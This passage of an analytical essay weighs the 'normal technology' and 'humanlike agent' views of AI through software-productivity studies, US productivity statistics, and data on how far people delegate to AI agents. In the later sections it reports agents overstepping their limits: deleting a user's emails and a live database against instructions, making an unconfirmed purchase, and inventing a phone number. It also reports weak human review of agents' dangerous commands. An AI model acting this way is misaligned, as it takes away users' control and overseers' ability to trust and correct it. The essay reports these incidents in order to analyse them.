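| A quarter fewer software engineers | Yes | 0.04 | 0.30 | 12% |
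| A quarter fewer software engineers | No | 0.96 | 0.70 | 58% |

The probabilities under the humanlike-agent view are low because several of its proponents expect strong AGI only after 2030. The second probability is higher than the first because AI that could replace programmers might arrive well before AI that could replace everybody.

Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their bet about engineers if software jobs fell by a quarter. Their wider view could still survive if displaced workers found work as easily as before, because programmers would then have moved into other jobs, as farm workers did. If reemployment also collapsed, that defence would fail. Some evidence will arrive before 2030. The next displacement survey is due in January 2028, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard that tracks the ADP figures by age and exposure.

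## Whether time saved on tasks turns into output and growth

The number of engineers employers need depends partly on how much more software each one can finish with AI. An engineer who writes code several times faster may not finish much more software, because the code still has to go through other steps before anyone can use it. Most jobs have the same problem, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that impressive AI will quickly lead to much faster economic growth.

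### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a job takes nine hours, of which three go on writing and six on meetings, checking and decisions. If AI makes the writing instantaneous and nothing else changes, the job takes six hours. The worker can then do one and a half jobs in the time that one used to take, so output rises by at most half. More generally,

**output compared with before = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)**

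where s is the share of the job that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI doubles the speed of a third of the job, output rises by 20%. At ten times the speed it rises by 43%, and at infinite speed by 50%. Once AI is ten times faster, further improvement on the same tasks can add only another 5%.

The real gain may be smaller, because AI can also lengthen the other steps. If checking the AI's work adds a tenth of the job's original time, output rises by only 30% even if the AI writes instantly.

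The limit looks very different if AI takes over the remaining steps too.

| Share of the job AI does instantly | Share left to people | Highest possible output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A third | Two thirds | 1.5 times |
| Half | Half | 2 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |
| 99% | 1% | 100 times |
| All | None | No limit from human labour |

Supporters of both views can accept this table but disagree about how far down it AI will get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding what to build and answering for the result, so they think that writing software instantly and perfectly would "only be a small change from the status quo". Strong AGI could by definition also decide what to build and check the result. Output would then depend on other limits, such as computing power, materials and how quickly customers can use what AI makes.

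Small gains today are weak evidence about which of them is right. When AI goes from doing a third of a job to half, possible output rises by a third, but when it goes from 90% to 99%, possible output rises tenfold. On the humanlike-agent view, output could therefore grow modestly for years and then very steeply, and the early years would look much as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

### From lines of code to finished software

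Software is a good place to test the bottleneck argument because developers' tools record most of the steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compares the pair 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date.

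The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent takes on a whole task and returns the result. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

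| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Accounts of this study differ because they quote different figures from it. The "eightfold" rise is in lines of code and covers interactive agents alone, while the 180% rise is in commits and covers all the tools together. Narayanan and Kapoor pair the eightfold rise with the 30% rise in releases, which also includes the effect of autocomplete. The figure for interactive agents alone is 20%, so their point is slightly stronger than they made it. But Demirer and colleagues could not measure how autonomous agents affect releases, so 30% may be too low for the three tools combined.

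Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI tends to write long code and developers discard much of it. In one dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of agents' code survived into developers' commits. But the gap between a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases is still large.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results, in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. Their best estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. Any value below 1 means that more of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. If human effort stays the same, then even unlimited output at one step can raise output at the next to no more than

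**(1 − 0.75)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59 times**

its old level. Here 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous step's output, and the exponent follows from the elasticity. Running the model through all five steps from lines of code to releases gives a limit of about 9.5% more releases, however much code AI writes. Autocomplete has already reached roughly that limit.

Interactive agents have exceeded it, increasing releases by 20%. If the model is roughly right, the agents must be helping with later steps as well as with writing code. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the large rise in pull requests, and think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI improves. A 20% increase in releases is far from transformative, but these results are some evidence that the bottleneck will shift.

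More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people have no time to find them, and their figures leave out software that companies write for their own use.

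Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms on both the code engineers write and the tasks they finish. After firms adopted AI agents, engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests, but the number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. As far as Chen and Stratton could tell, the tasks had not become bigger. Code review had become the bottleneck. It took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back.

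### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed, and gave them a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

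AI use explains only part of the rise. He et al. estimate that AI made developers 46% more productive by this measure, based on comparing each developer with co-workers in the same month. Two other methods gave a gain of only 14 to 18%, though He et al. think these understate an effect that grows with use. Developers do not seem to have inflated the measure by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was about 44% in newer parts of the company's code but only 12% in the oldest parts, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

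Review was again the difficulty, as each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by giving reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not have to undo more changes than before, which suggests that quality held up, at least in the short run.

This case supports both sides a little. The company took ten months to double one intermediate measure, even with unlimited access to AI tools and pressure from leadership, and nobody measured what the extra code achieved for customers. But when human review became the bottleneck, the company automated much of it within months. That is some evidence against forecasts that assume people will always do the checking.

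The two studies differ on why the gains grew. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect jumped after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, with no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Their test of new models was weak, however, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. If better models drive the gains, output can rise as fast as capability does, but if practice drives them, it will rise more slowly, as people learn.

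### What randomised trials have found

In the studies above, developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Trials that assign AI use at random avoid this problem. The best-known trials come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI.

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI cut the time needed by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. The uncertainty range for each group includes no effect.

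METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because developers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks for which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The speed-up might have been larger on the tasks that developers held back.

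People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial.

Another reason to discount large estimates of time saved is that engineers would not have built the same things without AI, as Epoch AI points out. Someone who uses AI to make a chart that would have taken a day by hand gains less than a day's worth of output if the chart wasn't worth a day's work.

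Researchers also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple figure for how much.

### Law and science

In some fields, workers can produce much more without making anyone better off. Narayanan, Kapoor and Justin Curl argued in February 2026 that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. Competition might keep prices from falling. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither is more likely to win, and the judge has twice as much to read. Regulation can do the same where only a licensed lawyer may give advice, because clients must still pay for the lawyer's time.

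Scientists also compete for jobs and space in journals. If everyone submits twice as many papers but journals publish the same number, researchers and reviewers do more work for each published paper.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in social science in which the company gave 400 researchers free access to Claude Code for two months. Six months later, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not put out more papers.

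This is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it looks. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. Many people in the control group also used AI. 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who received Claude Code. A large effect on the few researchers who changed how they worked could easily be undetectable in the average. A follow-up after two or three years would be much more informative.

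The tasks scientists use AI for may limit how much it speeds up research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from academic scientists to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. In experimental fields, much of the work happens in a laboratory, where faster reading saves little time. Even so, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

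### Output, productivity and labour's share in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US businesses outside farming increased their output at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 without any increase in hours worked. Output per hour therefore also grew at 4.9%, the fastest rate since 2020.

Growth over longer periods looks much more ordinary.

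| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but AI can't have started the improvement. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the improvement to the beginning of 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm had changed its work because of it. AI may be contributing now, but the extra time it saved workers in the year to early 2026 could account for only about half a percentage point of growth.

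Gains in software production alone would be hard to see in these figures. Coders make up about 3.7% of American workers. If each produced 30% more finished software, and its value rose in proportion, national output would rise by about 1.1% (0.037 × 0.30), or somewhat more because coders are well paid. Spread over four years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

Routine revisions to the data are just as large. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, and the revised figure a month later was 2.4%. Figures for single quarters vary even more. Quartz (2026) reported that the annual rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.3%, down from a first estimate of 0.8%. So one strong quarter is very little evidence for either view.

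Labour's share of income is more unusual. Workers received 52.7% of the value of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, but hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. Profit per unit of output grew by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

If AI were replacing workers, labour's share of income would fall, because more income would go to the owners of AI. But a falling share doesn't show that AI is replacing workers, because the share can also fall when companies raise profits by charging more or by selling equipment to firms that are building data centres.

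### Building data centres and using AI

Investment in AI can raise growth even if AI turns out to be useless. Suppose spending on data centres in a $30 trillion economy doubles from $300 billion to $600 billion in a year, and half the extra money goes on imported equipment. The other half adds $150 billion to output, or 0.5%. If spending then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year, and if it falls back to $300 billion, it lowers output by about the same amount it had added. But when companies get more done by using AI, output stays higher as long as they keep using it.

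Using output per hour removes some of this effect, because builders' hours count too, but not all of it. A chip designer that doubles its sales with the same staff raises national output per hour, and probably lowers labour's share of income, whether or not its customers gain anything from the chips.

A better test is to look at industries that use a lot of AI but don't supply it, such as insurance or accounting. If growth in output per hour speeds up more there than in similar industries that use little AI, investment is a less likely explanation. A fall in data-centre spending would also help test this, because growth in those industries should continue if AI is making its users more productive.

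### Why the statistics arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for years, with little visible effect on national output. Later research into the reason found that investment in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, trained staff and let more people make decisions.

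That kind of reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. If a tenth of a firm's staff spend a year redesigning how it works, the statistics count their hours but mostly don't count the new way of working as output. The benefit appears once the redesign is complete. Statistics also miss some benefits altogether, such as the evening of paperwork a free chatbot saves someone at home.

Estimates of past productivity growth can take a long time to settle. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figures for 2024 and 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. The new figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%. Yet in December the Bureau described 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020, so it must have since lowered the third-quarter figure.

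A defender of either view could use the lag to explain away disappointing figures for decades. To prevent that, forecasters should say in advance how long a lag they will allow and where they expect the gains to appear first.

### Growth by 2030 and 2035

Both sides expect ordinary growth until strong AGI arrives, so the difference between them depends heavily on when that happens. The table sets output per hour in 2026 at 100. The 20% annual growth rate after strong AGI is only an assumption, used to show how the timing matters.

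| Scenario | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at the long-run average of 2.2% a year | 109 | 122 |
| AI works like a very successful normal technology: 3% a year | 113 | 130 |
| 2.2% a year until strong AGI in 2030, then 20% a year | 109 | 271 |
| 2.2% a year until strong AGI at the end of 2035 | 109 | 122 |

In 2030, productivity would be higher in the successful version of the normal-technology view than in either scenario with strong AGI. By 2035, the difference would be enormous if strong AGI arrived in 2030, Kokotajlo's median as of November 2025, but invisible if it arrived in 2035, Lifland's median. Ordinary growth up to 2030 should therefore change people's views very little.

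Around 2000, as computers and the internet spread through offices and shops, American output per hour grew by more than 15% in five years, so AI could produce similar growth and still be a normal technology. But output per hour has not grown by 25% in any five-year period since the series began in 1947. Growth that fast in industries that use AI but don't supply it would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view.

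It may become clear earlier in software whether time saved on tasks turns into output. AI currently raises commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, about a sixth as much. If the increase in releases were more than half the increase in commits by 2029, and people were using the extra software, AI would have begun to remove the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

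## How much AI systems are allowed to do without supervision

Software companies lose some of the time AI saves because people have to check its work. They could get that time back by delegating more, which means letting AI act without a person checking each step. Delegation is also the most direct evidence on whether AI is a tool or an agent, because even a system that could run a bank is still a tool in practice if a clerk must approve each step. A much weaker system that trades its owner's money overnight without approval is already acting as an agent.

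In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares the knowledge workers of the future to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. But in an April 2025 debate with him, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described companies whose human chief executives must let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan thought we were "definitely headed for that world", though gradually and over decades.

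Delegation by itself doesn't refute the normal-technology view. The views differ on how soon people will hand over long and consequential tasks, and how little they will check. Cotra suggested that one early sign would be AI companies quickly giving their own systems authority to lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

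### Measures of delegation

No single number captures delegation, because an agent can run for hours on something trivial or do great damage in a second.

| Question | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How long does AI act alone? | Time between one human instruction and the next | A better model may finish sooner, which shortens the run |
| How much do people check? | Share of actions that a person approves | People may approve without reading |
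| What is at stake? | Share of actions that nobody can undo | A few rare actions may carry most of the risk |
| What does the law allow? | Tasks that AI may do with no human supervisor, and who pays for its mistakes | Permission may come long before or after people want to use it |
| What will insurers cover? | Price of insuring AI, compared with a person doing the same work | Insurers need years of claims to set a price |

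Liability rulings and insurance prices are slow to emerge but hard to fake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The airline was responsible for the chatbot, as it would be for any other tool. If insurers began to cover unsupervised agents for the same price as trained employees, that would be good evidence that the agents were about as safe, because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk.

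### What developers' records show

The most detailed figures come from the companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with software that customers had built on its models. Half of Claude Code runs lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest run in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then shortened a little as many new users arrived.

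This growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that habits change more slowly than capabilities. It also means delegation could grow a good deal without further progress in AI.

OpenAI's data suggest that people are delegating bigger tasks to AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In May, over 70% of users delegated a task that would take a person more than an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are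 transforming work*.

These figures describe how long a person would need, and the agent may take only minutes. Buteau reports in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* that the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while those of the heaviest 1% of users ran for at least 71 hours that day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff ran one agent at a time, compared with about two thirds of outside users.

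OpenAI's staff and its customers can use the same product, so the difference must come largely from something other than the model. Johnston and colleagues point to access to files, management expectations, skills and arrangements for reviewing the work. This supports the normal-technology view of what slows AI down. But *AI 2027* would also predict that heavy delegation appears first at OpenAI. Delegating a task also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

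### When approval stops being supervision

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action, unless the user turned this off. Anthropic found that new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in, as a manager does with a trusted employee.

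In the wider sample of software built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Claude itself made all of these estimates from limited context. Some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

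Requiring a person's approval may not provide much supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. Among 1,053 paid testers, human reviewers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic reviewer caught 89% of the planted commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default on most of its plans.

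In Anthropic's test, replacing human approval with automatic review would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 86% to 11%, even though the change appears to give agents much more autonomy. If this result is right, the share of actions that a person approves is close to useless as a measure of control. Anthropic benefits when customers use its agents more, so an independent test would be useful.

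Some businesses seem instead to be letting AI agents do less without supervision. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported on two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, 56% did. Companies rarely change their policies that fast, so differences between the two groups of respondents may explain much of the fall. Both figures also combine firms that already allow such changes with firms that only plan to.

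### Why 70% accuracy can mean two things

How much people should delegate depends on how reliable agents are. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency*: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it still works when someone rewords the instructions or a tool fails.
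- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Most tests of agents report only average accuracy. In his keynote, Narayanan explained that an accuracy of 70% could describe two very different agents. One always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three, so a company can assign it only those seven. The other agent has a 30% chance of failing on any task, so someone has to check everything it does.

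Rabanser and colleagues separate these cases with a score:

**outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²**

An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. The first agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so p is 1 or 0 and it scores 1. The second agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts, so it scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. Its chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row is only 17%.

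The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but overall reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Most of that gain was on τ-bench.

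Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations did minor or moderate harm, though wrong charges and refunds remained common. Newer models' confidence also matched their average success rate more closely, but they weren't consistently better at identifying which tasks they had failed. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is right on average, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

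The small rise in overall reliability is weaker support for the normal-technology view than it appears, because the overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness had little room to rise. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, but consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84.

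Consistency can also fall while an agent gets better, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The table shows this for an agent with the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
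| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

Two years of slow improvement show that agents have not been dependable so far, but they can't show that improvement will stay slow, because consistency must approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that there is still a large gap between what agents can do and what they do every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each software task in unfamiliar code.

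| Model | Runs with full marks | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |

GPT-6 Astra was fully reliable on 42% of the tasks it could solve, and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 19%, a difference that their similar average scores don't show. An engineer who can try several times and check the results would prefer Opus, but Astra is better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

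*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared how models did on ordinary tasks and on versions with added hazards. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. Among models that had four attempts, more of the loss came from tasks they could no longer solve at all than from tasks they now solved only sometimes. Some of what looks like unreliability in real use may therefore be a lack of ability.

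In 2025, Cotra suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two specific abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes. Once AI reached human level at these, reliability might improve quickly, without developers having to remove one kind of error after another. Narayanan thought a long delay was likely but accepted that it was "not logically required". Agents' ability to tell their failures from their successes is therefore the part of reliability to watch. By mid-2026, this ability had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, which is modest evidence for Narayanan's view.

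### An agent that published an iPhone app

Benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because developers can train models on very similar tasks. Benchmarks can also understate it, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks an agent that could otherwise have done the task. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in the real world. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers closely study the records of a few runs instead of computing an average score.

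Their project, CRUX, began by asking an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, running in the open-source program OpenClaw. The programming was meant to be easy. The researchers wanted to test whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, which included certificates, a published privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff.

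The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 setting the agent up, and did two practice runs. The agent then took 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. About $25 of that was for building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was for having the agent check every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

A person had to open the developer account and approve publication because Apple's rules require it. The agent needed one other, avoidable intervention when it couldn't find login details it already had. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the right one, and the researchers didn't notice until later. The sound switch in the finished app doesn't work.

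The run is good evidence that agents could already do this. A month before publishing, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. But the run is very poor evidence about how often an agent would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The invented phone number had no consequences here, but an invented figure on a tax return could be expensive, and a person who checks only the final result will miss that sort of error.

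Other open-world tests have put money at risk. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude planned poorly and gave excessive discounts, which cost the shop nearly all its revenue. A later version reported a profit each week, although journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still got it to give its stock away. Andon Labs has since given an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the job of hiring human staff. This is a lot of authority for software, but the company can afford to lose the shop.

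### Two predictions about personal assistants

In the 2025 debate, Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if a fairly general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box appeared in 2025 or 2026. The assistant would send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be "a big shift" and would "significantly change my evaluation". It would mean developers had overcome about half a dozen barriers in a year or two, including poor reliability, cost, and attackers who plant instructions for an agent in the material it reads.

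With less than a month of 2026 left, this hasn't clearly happened. OpenClaw comes close in what it can attempt, since it can use a browser and an email account. But the CRUX researchers needed eight hours to prepare it, including time for their own monitoring. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that it began deleting them anyway. Newer models may do better, but in July 2026 Narayanan said that an agent could for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision.

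The prediction's only resolution criterion is whether Narayanan would want the product, so he is in effect the judge. Suppose the chance of such an assistant by the end of 2026 is 10% on the normal-technology view and 30% on the humanlike-agent view. An undecided reader's confidence in the normal-technology view should then rise from 50% to about 56% if no such assistant arrives, and fall to 25% if one does.

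The other prediction, made jointly in Asterisk, is that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Whether this seems too pessimistic depends on what "reliably" means. An agent that can get an app through Apple's submission process can surely complete a booking some of the time. But if a booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make a mistake in about 18% of bookings (1 − 0.99²⁰). To get 99% of bookings right, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, unless it could catch its own errors.

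A fair test would need many bookings, since it would take about 300 in a row without a mistake to give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Even that result would do little to separate the two views, because neither group ruled out either outcome. How little the agent had practised on real travel websites would matter more, since Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiments would develop a real-world ability mostly in a laboratory.

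### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis are the clearest case of people delegating to AI with lives at stake. Nobody sits at the wheel, and the passenger can't approve each turn. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

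That is a very good record, but it is weaker evidence about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we might expect about three deaths if humans had driven the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

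Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. An average over 270 million miles can hide this kind of failure, so a low crash rate can't by itself show that a fleet is safe in unusual conditions.

Much of this fits the normal-technology view. Self-driving was slow to arrive, and a regulator was able to withdraw permission for one kind of road while leaving the rest of the service running. It also fits Narayanan's rule that an agent can have only two of his three properties, since Waymo's system is unsupervised and does high-stakes work but can only drive. But it counts against the assumption that people will always insist on a human in control when lives are at stake, because passengers stopped insisting once the service was good enough.

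If hospitals or banks let a general-purpose agent make consequential decisions without review for several years, with ordinary insurance, that would be a clear exception to Narayanan's rule. If this became common by 2030, it would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view, though a few pilot projects would not be.

### What incidents can show

Summer Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Rabanser and colleagues list similar cases from 2025. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. These cases show that agents can exceed their instructions, which people on both sides already expected. Those who see AI as a normal technology consider these the faults of an immature product, while those who see it as a humanlike agent think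 they may be early signs of systems that pursue goals of their own.

A reliability failure and a hidden aim may produce the same outward behaviour, so the cause matters. The instruction to wait seems to have dropped out of the agent's working memory when it processed Yue's much larger real inbox. That would make this a reliability failure, with no sign of a hidden aim. The agent later said that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is little evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever happened.

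Measuring how often agents exceed their authority is more informative than collecting anecdotes. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. That rate is far too high for important unsupervised work. But it depends on which situations the researchers chose to test, so it can't be taken as the rate in daily use. Repeating the same test on each new generation of models would be more useful, because it would show whether agents were exceeding their authority less often.

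Counting published incidents is worse, because the number depends on how much people use agents and how carefully companies look. The number of serious incidents is roughly

**runs × share that exceed instructions × share of those that could do serious harm × share that safeguards miss**

Suppose agents make a million runs a day and exceed their instructions in 1% of them. If one in a thousand of those 10,000 runs could do serious harm, and safeguards miss a tenth of the dangerous ones, there will be one serious incident a day. If use grows tenfold and nothing else changes, there will be ten a day, even though the agents behave no worse. A company that improves its monitoring may also report more incidents just because it finds more.

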